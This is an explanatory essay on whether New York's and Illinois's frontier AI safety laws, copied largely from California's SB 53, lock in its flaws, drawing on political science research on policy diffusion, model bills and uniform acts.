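# Does copying the first frontier AI law lock in its flaws?

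## The first frontier AI laws and the worry about copying them

A frontier AI law puts duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models because of the large-scale harm those models might cause. Three American states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed a similar law, and the Daily Herald reported that Illinois governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for this when he signed his state's law.

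The three texts share most of their definitions and many whole sentences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes them as built on the same "core regulatory template". Under that template, developers must write down and publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The laws set no minimum level of safety, require no permit before release, and give people harmed by a model no new right to compensation. Lawyers and legislators who want more than this worry that states copying a law will also copy its mistakes, and that once several states have agreed on publishing duties, it may be harder to make developers pay for harm or get permission before release. California nearly adopted a different kind of law first.

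### SB 1047 and the veto

In late August 2024, both houses of the California Legislature passed a much stricter bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some models made by further training a covered model.

Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. It also had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at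 least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

The state's Attorney General could sue over violations and recover damages, including punitive damages. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Since the bill's main category began at $100 million of training cost, the maximum penalties started at about $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve yearly updates to the computing thresholds.

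Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected more to what the bill regulated than to its remedies. He wrote that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not mention liability by name, but he called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors and rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

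The law he signed exactly a year later keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the duty of care, the audits, the shutdown requirement and the suits for damages.

### The three laws as enacted

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote his next bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that he presented it as a blueprint for other states.

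The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Companies that only use, host or build on another firm's model fall outside both tiers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes the same point about New York's law, which has the same definition.

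The central duty is that each large developer must publish a safety framework (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework") describing how it handles ten matters. These include the capability levels at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and its use of outside evaluators. The statute does not set the danger level or define which safeguards are enough, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious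 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

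New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a bill closer in spirit to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after she and legislative leaders had agreed to change it. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main changes as a $500 million revenue test, lower penalties and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that dropped the deployment ban and took much of its wording from California's law. Hochul signed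 the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's final text has some provisions of its own. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the new office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements through regulation rather than new legislation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version omits the audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

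Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

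The statutory texts from the California Legislature, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly compare as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations, later fine-tuning included | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
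| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, described "in detail" | Same, from 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, by the time of release; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
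| Whistleblower rules | No retaliation or gag clauses against staff who manage safety risks; anonymous channel at large developers | None in the act | Close to California's, plus a change to the state's general Whistleblower Act |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly and independent, from 1 January 2028 |
| Penalties (large developers, through the Attorney General) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
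| Private lawsuits | Whistleblowers may sue | No right to sue over violations of the act | No right to sue over violations of the act |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

California's start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), since the statute does not state one.

The laws also provide for their own revision, to different degrees. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their states' acts in annual reports, due from 2028 and 2029 respectively. California's legislature also found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that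 time". All three laws leave existing legal duties and remedies unchanged.

### Four designs, one developer

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company finds in its own tests that the unfiltered model gives someone with basic laboratory skills real help in making a dangerous virus. It has filters that block most such answers, and it wants to release the model.

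Under a transparency law like California's, the company publishes its framework, including the point at which it treats biological capability as dangerous. It also summarizes its tests and their results in a report released with the model. If its framework permits release with the filters it has promised, it can release the model the same day. The Attorney General can act if the summary was misleading or the company never installed the filters.

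An audit requirement brings in an outside firm to read the unredacted test results and check whether the filters exist and work as the company's framework describes. Under Illinois's version, the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework and met the act's reporting duties. An audit law could also require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Under a liability regime, the company may release its model without showing anyone anything first, but if a user makes the virus and people die, a court can order the company to pay. Under a negligence rule, it pays if it took less than reasonable care; under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. SB 1047 was close to a negligence rule, although the Attorney General, not the victims, would have brought suit. Courts would have had to consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully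 the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models. Ordinary negligence law might already cover such a case, but a liability regime would remove some of the doubt by writing the duty into statute for frontier models.

Under licensing, officials decide whether a company may release a model. The company applies and submits its tests, and release is illegal until the agency approves. The agency can refuse or demand stronger filters first. None of the state bills required such approval. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the model does not have to pass a test.

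Legislatures can combine these designs. SB 1047 included audits, damages and a release ban. SB 53 relies on transparency alone, and Illinois has added an audit to that approach. Lawyers often call laws like SB 53 "transparency-only", which is fair, though these laws also require companies to do what they have published.

### What would count as lock-in

Economists and political scientists have studied "lock-in" in a strong sense, in which an inferior arrangement persists, although a better one was available, because the burden of switching outweighs the benefit. In ordinary speech the term can mean little more than that a law is still in place. For a copied law, the stronger claim requires that the original has a flaw, that another state copied that flaw, and that the copy made the flaw harder to repair than it would otherwise have been.

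The part about repair is the hardest to assess, because it compares the actual world with one in which New York and Illinois had written their own laws or none. Suppose a liability bill fails in Illinois in 2028. If it fails because the large developers fight it as some of them fought SB 1047, copying does not explain the failure, because SB 1047 died before any state had a frontier AI law to copy. If it fails because legislators refuse to diverge from two other states, or because companies have built their compliance around one shared text and lobby to keep it, copying is partly responsible. Both causes could easily affect the same vote.

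The test also has to be applied to each flaw separately. California's law does not require audits, and Illinois did not copy that omission, but it did copy the absence of any new liability for harm. The question is whether the adoption of California's text in New York and Illinois has made it harder for a state or Congress to enact liability or licensing for frontier developers than it would have been without the copying.

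According to the entrenchment view, copying the first frontier AI law has locked in its flaws, or soon will. Each copy gives companies, agencies and legislators another reason to treat publishing duties as settled policy, and anyone who wants more than that must argue against a norm as well as the industry.

Others see a modest first law as a stepping stone. A modest bill can become law where SB 1047 could not. Once in force, it gives the state incident reports and trained officials, and later states can build on it, as Illinois did with audits.

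Others worry that strict rules will spread. AI changes quickly, so a detailed mandate may soon be obsolete, and copying it would repeat the mistake across states. John Bailey makes part of this argument in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. People who hold the stepping-stone view could agree, though they would emphasize that transparency is only a starting point.

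## How laws spread from state to state

All three views assume that one state's law changes what other states do. Political scientists call this process policy diffusion, and they have studied when and why it happens for more than half a century. The reason matters for frontier AI laws. A legislature might adopt California's text because it has learned from the law's good results, or because it wants to look like California, in which case it may take on flaws that nobody has examined.

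### Four mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways one government's law can affect another's: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion.

Lawmakers learn when they adopt a policy because they judge that it succeeded elsewhere. The success may be political. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, notes that legislators also copy policies they expect to help them win reelection or advance their careers. Results take months or years to appear and remain relevant afterwards, so learning should have a lasting effect. Lawmakers who learn will copy successes and pass over failures, and this selectivity distinguishes learning from other ways policies spread.

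When governments compete economically, officials consider whether a rule will drive business away or attract it. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town, and may act once the next town does. Competition can also push governments towards the same rule where uniformity itself is useful, as in infrastructure. This pressure depends on how easily customers or companies can move, and it lasts as long as the rules differ.

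Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it. Shipan and Volden compare learning to keeping your hand off a hot burner after seeing someone else get burned, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. Imitators copy prestigious governments and pay little attention to results. If they don't copy a law quickly, they don't copy it at all.

Coercion usually comes from a higher level of government. For example, the threat of losing federal highway money pushed states to lower speed limits and raise the drinking age. Coercion is the easiest mechanism to trace, because an order or funding condition comes before the change and affects governments with very different politics at once. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 also used coercion. It directed the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws and raised the prospect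 of withholding infrastructure funds, according to *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

Governor Hochul and New York's legislative leaders settled their changes to the RAISE Act before California's law took effect, so they had no results from it to study. They could learn only the political lesson that California's governor had signed it after vetoing a stricter bill. Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026, had at most a few months of experience with California's law to draw on.

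### Measuring diffusion

Jack Walker began the modern research in 1969 by comparing when states adopted 88 programs. He scored states by how early they tended to act and looked for groups of states that adopted policies in a similar order. Other researchers doubted whether such scores were comparable across policies and over time, and the field moved towards studying one policy at a time (Boehmke and Skinner 2012).

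Earlier researchers had mostly explained a state's adoption of a policy either by its own wealth and politics or by the example of its neighbours, and had tested the two explanations separately. In *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, Berry and Berry (1990) supplied the method for testing both in one model. Their model used event-history analysis, a technique for studying events such as bankruptcies and deaths in other fields.

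The researcher builds a table with one row for each state in each year. A row gets a 1 if the state adopted the policy that year and a 0 if it did not. Once a state adopts, it drops out of the table, because it cannot adopt the same policy for the first time twice. The states that remain are "at risk" of adopting, and the probability that one of them does so in a given year is the hazard rate. In a simple form, the model is:

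log(odds that state *i* adopts in year *t*, given that it has not yet done so) = *a* + *b* × (state *i*'s own traits) + *c* × (number of earlier adopters near state *i*)

The odds are the probability of adopting divided by the probability of not adopting. *a* sets the starting level, *b* measures the effect of the state's own traits, and *c* measures the effect of earlier adopters. The researcher finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the observed ones and zeros most likely.

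Here is an example with invented numbers. An ordinary state has a 1 percent chance of passing a frontier AI law in any year, or odds of 1 to 99. Being wealthy multiplies those odds by four, and each earlier adopter nearby doubles them, so *b* and *c* are the logarithms of four and two. A wealthy state with no earlier adopters nearby has odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of 3.9 percent. Two earlier adopters nearby raise its odds to 16 to 99, or 13.9 percent. Over three years, with nothing else changing, the state has a 36 percent chance of adopting a law with those two neighbors and an 11 percent chance without them. Diffusion explains the gap of 25 percentage points.

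Berry and Berry applied their version of the model to state lotteries. New Hampshire started the first in 1964, and 27 states had one by 1986, but only about 3 percent of the rows in the study's table recorded an adoption. States were more likely to adopt a lottery in an election year for governor, when incomes were high, when fewer residents belonged to fundamentalist churches, and when more of their neighbours had one. For a state with average finances, income and church membership, the estimated chance of adopting in an election year was 1.3 percent if no neighbour had a lottery, 4.2 percent if two did and 23.4 percent if six did. In the year after an election, that chance rose only from 0.1 percent with no such neighbours to 6.5 percent with six. Neighbours' lotteries had most effect where politicians already had reasons of their own to act.

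However, the lottery results do not show why states followed their neighbours. Officials might have learned from neighbouring lotteries, cited them to defend the decision to sceptical voters, or worried about residents crossing the border to buy tickets.

The approach became standard. In *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?*, Mallinson (2021) reviewed research on the American states from 1990 to 2018 by looking for studies that mentioned both "policy diffusion" and "Berry and Berry".

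### Smoking rules in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden used the same kind of model to separate the four mechanisms. They followed all 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000 and recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each one first restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to cigarettes. They controlled for city size, income, education, state smoking rates, the strength of tobacco lobbying and other local conditions.

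They gave each mechanism its own measure, and first estimated each mechanism's effect separately:

| Mechanism | Situation compared | Change in a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Similar local rules cover 10 percentage points more of the state's population | 49 percent higher |
| Competition | Three nearby cities of the same size lack the rule, compared with having no near neighbours | 14 percent lower |
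| Imitation | The nearest larger city in the state already has the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state has its own law on the subject | 26 percent lower |
| Coercion | The state bars or limits local rules | 94 percent lower |

Coercion worked from states to cities here, because a state law made a city rule less necessary or, where the state preempted local rules, nearly pointless. The prospect of preemption could also prompt a rush of local rules. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which gave local governments three months to pass their own smoking rules before its preemption law took effect. Local governments passed 89 in those three months, compared with 16 in all the years before.

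When Shipan and Volden estimated all four mechanisms together, the imitation estimate fell by more than half, mostly because cities that seemed to be following their larger neighbour were also learning from other cities across the state. The learning estimate fell by about a fifth and the competition estimate by a quarter, while the coercion estimate hardly changed. Studies that test for only one mechanism can therefore attribute another mechanism's effects to it.

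Imitation faded faster than learning or competition. When Shipan and Volden looked at which cities had acted two years earlier, the imitation effect was only about half as large and barely distinguishable from zero, while learning and competition lost less than a quarter of their strength. Imitation was also weaker in bigger cities. A larger neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 but by 34 percent in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Big cities learned more from others, and Shipan and Volden attribute both differences to their larger and more professional governments.

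The weakest part of this design is its measure of learning, which captures officials' opportunity to learn, not whether they looked at results. Shipan and Volden defend it on the grounds that cities rarely repealed smoking rules and that health researchers had found the rules reduced smoking without hurting restaurants. Nobody has comparable evidence about frontier AI laws, so a growing number of adopters would not show that lawmakers had learned the laws work.

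### Shared causes

Two states can pass the same law in quick succession without either influencing the other. They may face the same problem, have the same party in power, or hear from the same lobbyists. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes convergence, in which states' policies grow more alike, from diffusion, which is one process that can cause convergence.

With event-history data, it is easy to mistake similarity between neighbouring states for influence. Suppose neighbours have no influence, but ten wealthy states bordering one another each have a 20 percent chance of adopting a law in any year, while the other forty each have a 1 percent chance. After three years, about five of the wealthy states and one of the others will have the law. In the fourth year, the states with several adopting neighbours will mostly be wealthy, and they will adopt far more often than the rest. A researcher who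 left wealth out of the model would find a strong neighbour effect where none exists. Berry and Berry's model guards against this by including a state's own traits, but only those the researcher thinks of and can measure.

Denford and colleagues give a reason to suspect that the AI laws have a shared cause. They examined 385 state AI bills and found two combinations of traits that went with high legislative activity: a young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations, so any of them might have been expected to act early, with or without California's example. However, the evidence covers AI bills of every kind, and most do not resemble SB 53. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that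 about one in four created only a task force, a study or a report. Researchers therefore need to define narrowly which kind of law they are tracking before they ask whether it spread.

Three adopters are also too few for a reliable estimate. Mallinson and Jansa examined 83 policies that eventually reached at least 42 states and found that key results of event-history studies changed depending on how far a policy had spread when researchers ran the analysis. A pattern among the first few adopters may therefore not hold for later ones.

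New York's case suggests a way to tell copying from a shared cause. Its legislature passed a stricter bill before Newsom signed SB 53, so New York was going to consider a frontier AI law anyway. California's influence shows in the content of the final act. A shared cause can explain why two states regulate the same companies within months of each other, but it does not easily explain why their laws use the same sentences. Later researchers therefore compare the texts of laws as well as their dates.

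### Do states copy what works?

The best-known evidence that states copy successful policies comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, a federal and state scheme that insures children in poorer families. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) compared every pair of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to find what made one state's program move towards another's. States with successful policies were more likely to be models than states with failing ones. Evidence of success mattered more when a change would lower costs than when it would raise them, and more to legislatures than to administrative agencies.

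This method also has a shared-cause problem. If several states cut costs in the same year for their own reasons, each will look as though it has moved towards states that already had a cheaper program. Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, argued that the paired design can confuse emulation with convergence, and proposed a modified version that led to different conclusions about state pain management policy. Gilardi (2010) called learning a "particularly elusive hypothesis", but thought it too pessimistic to conclude that decades of research had found little systematic evidence of it.

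Volden's finding is still informative, but it comes from children's health insurance, where results are unusually easy to measure because officials can count insured children and dollars spent every year. A frontier AI law is meant to prevent rare disasters, so a year without one is little evidence that the law worked. Lawmakers looking to California will find it easier to learn what the law costs companies, whether it hurt the governor politically, and how the industry responded than whether it prevented a disaster. If Volden's result about costs carries over, evidence that a rule can be made cheaper will influence other states more than evidence that it should be made stronger.

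### Do later states strengthen or weaken a law?

Later adopters often change the laws they borrow, which political scientists call reinvention. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, describe a long disagreement over whether these changes make laws more or less comprehensive. Glick and Hays, in a 1991 study of living will laws, which let people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance, argued that laws become more comprehensive as later legislators learn from earlier adopters and add provisions. Mooney and Lee found similar growth in the abortion reforms that states passed before *Roe v. Wade*. Clark had suggested in 1985 that the first states to act are the ones willing to move furthest from existing policy, and that later states will be more cautious. Hays, comparing three policies in 1996, found that states with a greater social need for a policy tended to adopt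 less comprehensive versions.

The studies do not settle which pattern is usual. They also measure only part of a law's strength, because researchers typically counted how many of a policy's possible provisions each state included. A law with more provisions scored higher even if its penalties were trivial.

Frontier AI laws passed after California's have been stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Illinois added independent audits. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents but left out protections for whistleblowers. These changes all keep California's basic design. A state that replaced publishing duties with liability for harm would probably not be counted as modifying California's law in a study of how laws change as they spread, because it would have adopted a different policy. Evidence that later states add provisions therefore gives more reason to hope for more audits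 and shorter deadlines than for liability or licensing.

### Which legislatures copy the text

Jansa and colleagues studied reinvention through the wording of laws. They collected nearly 400 bills on twelve policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, including "stand your ground" self-defence laws and "safe haven" laws, which let parents give up a newborn safely. They aimed for a balance of economic and social policies, liberal and conservative policies, and policies with and without a model bill (a ready-made draft from an outside group).

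Each law's score is the highest similarity between its wording and that of any earlier state's version. The measure, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in two texts. Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 100, and two with no words in common score 0. The average for the twelve policies was 63.

Laws can have a high score and still do different things. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 88 against Florida's 2005 law, yet it extended legal protection to people who use deadly force at work. A few new sentences in a copied text can change its effect considerably, as the Illinois audit provisions did.

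Jansa and colleagues also estimated a state's decision to adopt a policy separately from its decision about wording. Legislatures with longer sessions, larger staffs and higher salaries copied less. The expected similarity score for the most professional legislature, California's, was about 21 points lower than for the least professional, New Hampshire's, on one index of professionalism and 14 points lower on another. Spending on staff appeared to be the main reason, but that result did not hold up under a second statistical method, and Jansa and colleagues call it suggestive. Model bills raised the score by about nine points.

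Later adopters copied more than early ones. Jansa and colleagues read this as a sign that states experiment at first and then settle on common terms. If frontier AI laws follow the same pattern, the first few states' wording will have disproportionate influence, and a fourth or fifth state will be less likely to rewrite it.

Copying can bring mistakes with it. In 2015 Indiana combined provisions that South Carolina and Texas had passed separately into one religious freedom law, and the combination left room for businesses to discriminate against gay customers. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because its sponsors had copied a reference to the wrong federal statute from a model bill. Indiana's legislators amended their law soon after passing it, so a copied flaw need not last if its effects are visible and enough people object. But flaws in a law meant to prevent rare catastrophes may not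 become visible until much later.

Later work offers some reassurance. Hansen and Jansa (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, compared 18 policies and found that states rewrote complex policies more than simple ones. Legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies about as often as well-funded ones. Frontier AI is a complex subject, so the close match between the three state laws is somewhat surprising.

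New York and Illinois more likely chose to match California's text than copied it for lack of staff. Both legislatures could write their own. Jansa and colleagues, who rank California's legislature as the most professional in the country, treat Illinois's as fairly professional, and New York's sat for 458 days in 2009 and 2010. The two states may have wanted to spare companies different rules, get the governor's signature or borrow wording that had survived a political fight. Political similarity may also have helped. *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies* (LaCombe, Audero and Spicka, 2025) traced the text of state bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy, and found that states borrowed more from others with similar party control, ideology and legislative professionalism.

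Researchers have more recently asked whether copied laws work less well. In an interview for Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), Jansa described research that used organ donor registration as one test. Copying was associated with about a 12 percent reduction in success. He added that having the policy at all still gets a state "most of the way there".

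## Model bills and uniform acts

States also copy model bills, which companies, advocacy groups and associations write for legislators to introduce. A uniform act is a model bill meant to give every state the same law. Who writes the bill affects lock-in, because some authors maintain their texts for decades and others lose interest once a bill has passed.

### Who writes the drafts

Companies and trade associations draft bills that cut their costs or protect them from lawsuits. Advocacy groups draft them to spread a cause, and some also want attention and donations. Associations of legislators draft them to save their members work. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, drafts them because it wants every state to have the same law. None of these groups keeps intellectual property rights in a draft after a legislature enacts it. *Law as a Byproduct*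 (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 2011) argues that people outside government therefore write laws mostly as a by-product of other work, with mixed motives.

The best-known source of business-backed drafts is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) describes its membership as about 2,000 state lawmakers, mostly Republicans, and several hundred companies, think tanks and foundations. Lawmakers paid $50 a year and private members $7,000 to $25,000.

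An ALEC bill begins in a task force of legislators and company representatives, and company lawyers often write the first draft. The task force votes on it, and the company members can block a draft that most of the legislators support. If ALEC's board also approves, ALEC publishes the bill and its member legislators introduce it in their own states. ALEC then answers their research questions and sends witnesses to testify. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings, disguising them a little and calling them his own.

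### Which legislators use them

Legislators might use these drafts because they agree with business, or because they lack the time and staff to write their own. Hertel-Fernandez found support for both explanations when he compared a leaked ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 enactments in 49 states in 1995, with a survey of state legislators from the same year. His model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy work, and about two where they spent the most. It predicted eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. Weak legislatures relied on ALEC far more than strong ones in conservative states, but hardly more in liberal states.

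He found the same pattern among 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those who led no committee took about 17 percent of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more leadership posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35 and 10 percent.

ALEC compiled the scorecard, which covers only one year, but Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all its entries to real laws in the ten states he checked. He could not show that better-staffed legislatures would have rejected the same bills. In 1995, Illinois legislators introduced 52 ALEC bills, the most in the country, and enacted 11. California legislators introduced 41 and New York legislators introduced 37, but both states were near the bottom for enactments. A part-time legislature with no AI specialists has more reason to accept a finished text, so ready-made drafts may matter more for the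 tenth frontier AI law than for the first three.

### Copying a state or copying a group

Adoption dates cannot show whether one state copied another or both copied the same draft. *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks* (Garrett and Jansa, 2015) instead compares the wording of state laws and interest groups' model bills, and links each law to the law or model bill it most resembles. It covers two subjects, limits on insurance coverage for abortion and the justified use of force. On both, the interest group was at the centre of the resulting network, which suggests that legislators usually started from the group's draft.

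Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.948 out of 1 for similarity to ALEC's model bill in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015). It scored lower against Florida's statute, at 88 out of 100, in a later study by Jansa, Hansen and Gray. Oklahoma therefore probably worked from the model bill, though the two studies may have prepared their texts differently.

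However, Florida acted before ALEC issued its model bill. An interest group can therefore spread the first state's policy to states whose legislators never read the original statute. Garrett and Jansa chose two subjects with prominent model bills, so their result does not show how often this happens. LaCombe and colleagues found that states borrowed from both interest groups and other states when legislating on conversion therapy and gender-affirming care.

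### Ten thousand copied bills

In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much broader count. Reporters gathered more than 2,100 model bills from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews, and used software to compare them with nearly 1 million bills, most introduced between 2010 and October 2018. The software looked for a shared keyword, such as "guns", and then for a shared string of at least six words, after reducing each word to its root. It scored each match out of 100 using the longest shared string and the numbers of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words.

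Reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They found at least 10,000, of which more than 2,100 became law and more than 4,000 benefited industry. The Center for Public Integrity estimates that another 10,000 lower-scoring bills were probably copies too. The method also missed copies of private model bills and bills that took an idea but not its wording.

The reporters presented this as the first such measurement, but Farrell (2019) disputed that in *The Lavatories of Democracy*. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin) had already traced 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 laws from 1995 to 2013 to one business group's proposals.

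Many sponsors of copied bills did not know where the text came from. USA Today interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew that their bill came from a model, and 20 either did not know its source or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 copied bills and was stunned to learn this. In his chamber, members invite co-sponsors with short memos that need not mention who wrote the bill.

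Two of the campaigns bear on what might follow a first frontier AI law. In 2011 Arizona created school vouchers for students with disabilities, with wording from the Goldwater Institute, ALEC and another advocacy group. Legislators expanded the program in a series of bills until it covered every student. Goldwater's chief executive defended starting small and building from there. Voters rejected the universal version in 2018 by 65% to 35%, but the case still supports the stepping-stone view, since a modest first law led to much bigger ones. In this case, organizations also had the next draft ready each time.

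The other campaign sought to limit corporate liability. An ALEC bill required people with asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 enacted it. Reporters found more than 80 bills that limited the public's ability to sue corporations. A state that tried to make AI developers pay for harm would face groups with long experience defeating such laws, whether or not other states had copied California.

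### How a uniform act is made

The Uniform Law Commission (2026) dates from 1892 and has more than 350 members, including practising lawyers, judges, law professors and legislators. *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* sets out the stages of its work. First, a study committee considers whether a subject needs a uniform act. If the Commission proceeds, a drafting committee writes one, usually with a law professor as its "reporter", or principal drafter. The American Bar Association sends advisers, and interest groups can send observers to the meetings, which are open to the public.

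Commissioners then read the draft line by line at their annual meeting. Final approval takes a vote by states, with at least 20 in favour. In July 2026 the Commission approved four acts, all of which it had debated at its 2025 meeting.

The Uniform Law Commission's approval of an act does not change any state's law. Commissioners then ask their own legislatures to enact the text, and local objections begin again. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) describes two examples in Pennsylvania, where an act on debt-collection judgments will probably need changes to satisfy a legal aid group, and one on recording police interrogations faces opposition from the police union and some prosecutors.

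### Two acts from the same summer

In July 1999 the Commission approved two acts on electronic commerce. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives electronic signatures and records the same legal force as paper ones when the parties have agreed to deal electronically. It leaves most other contract law unchanged. Forty-nine states have enacted it, and New York has its own statute on the subject.

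The far more ambitious Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act set out contract rules for software and other computer information, from warranties to remedies for breach. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Iowa, North Carolina, Vermont and West Virginia passed laws to shield their residents from it, and the Commission stopped promoting it in 2003.

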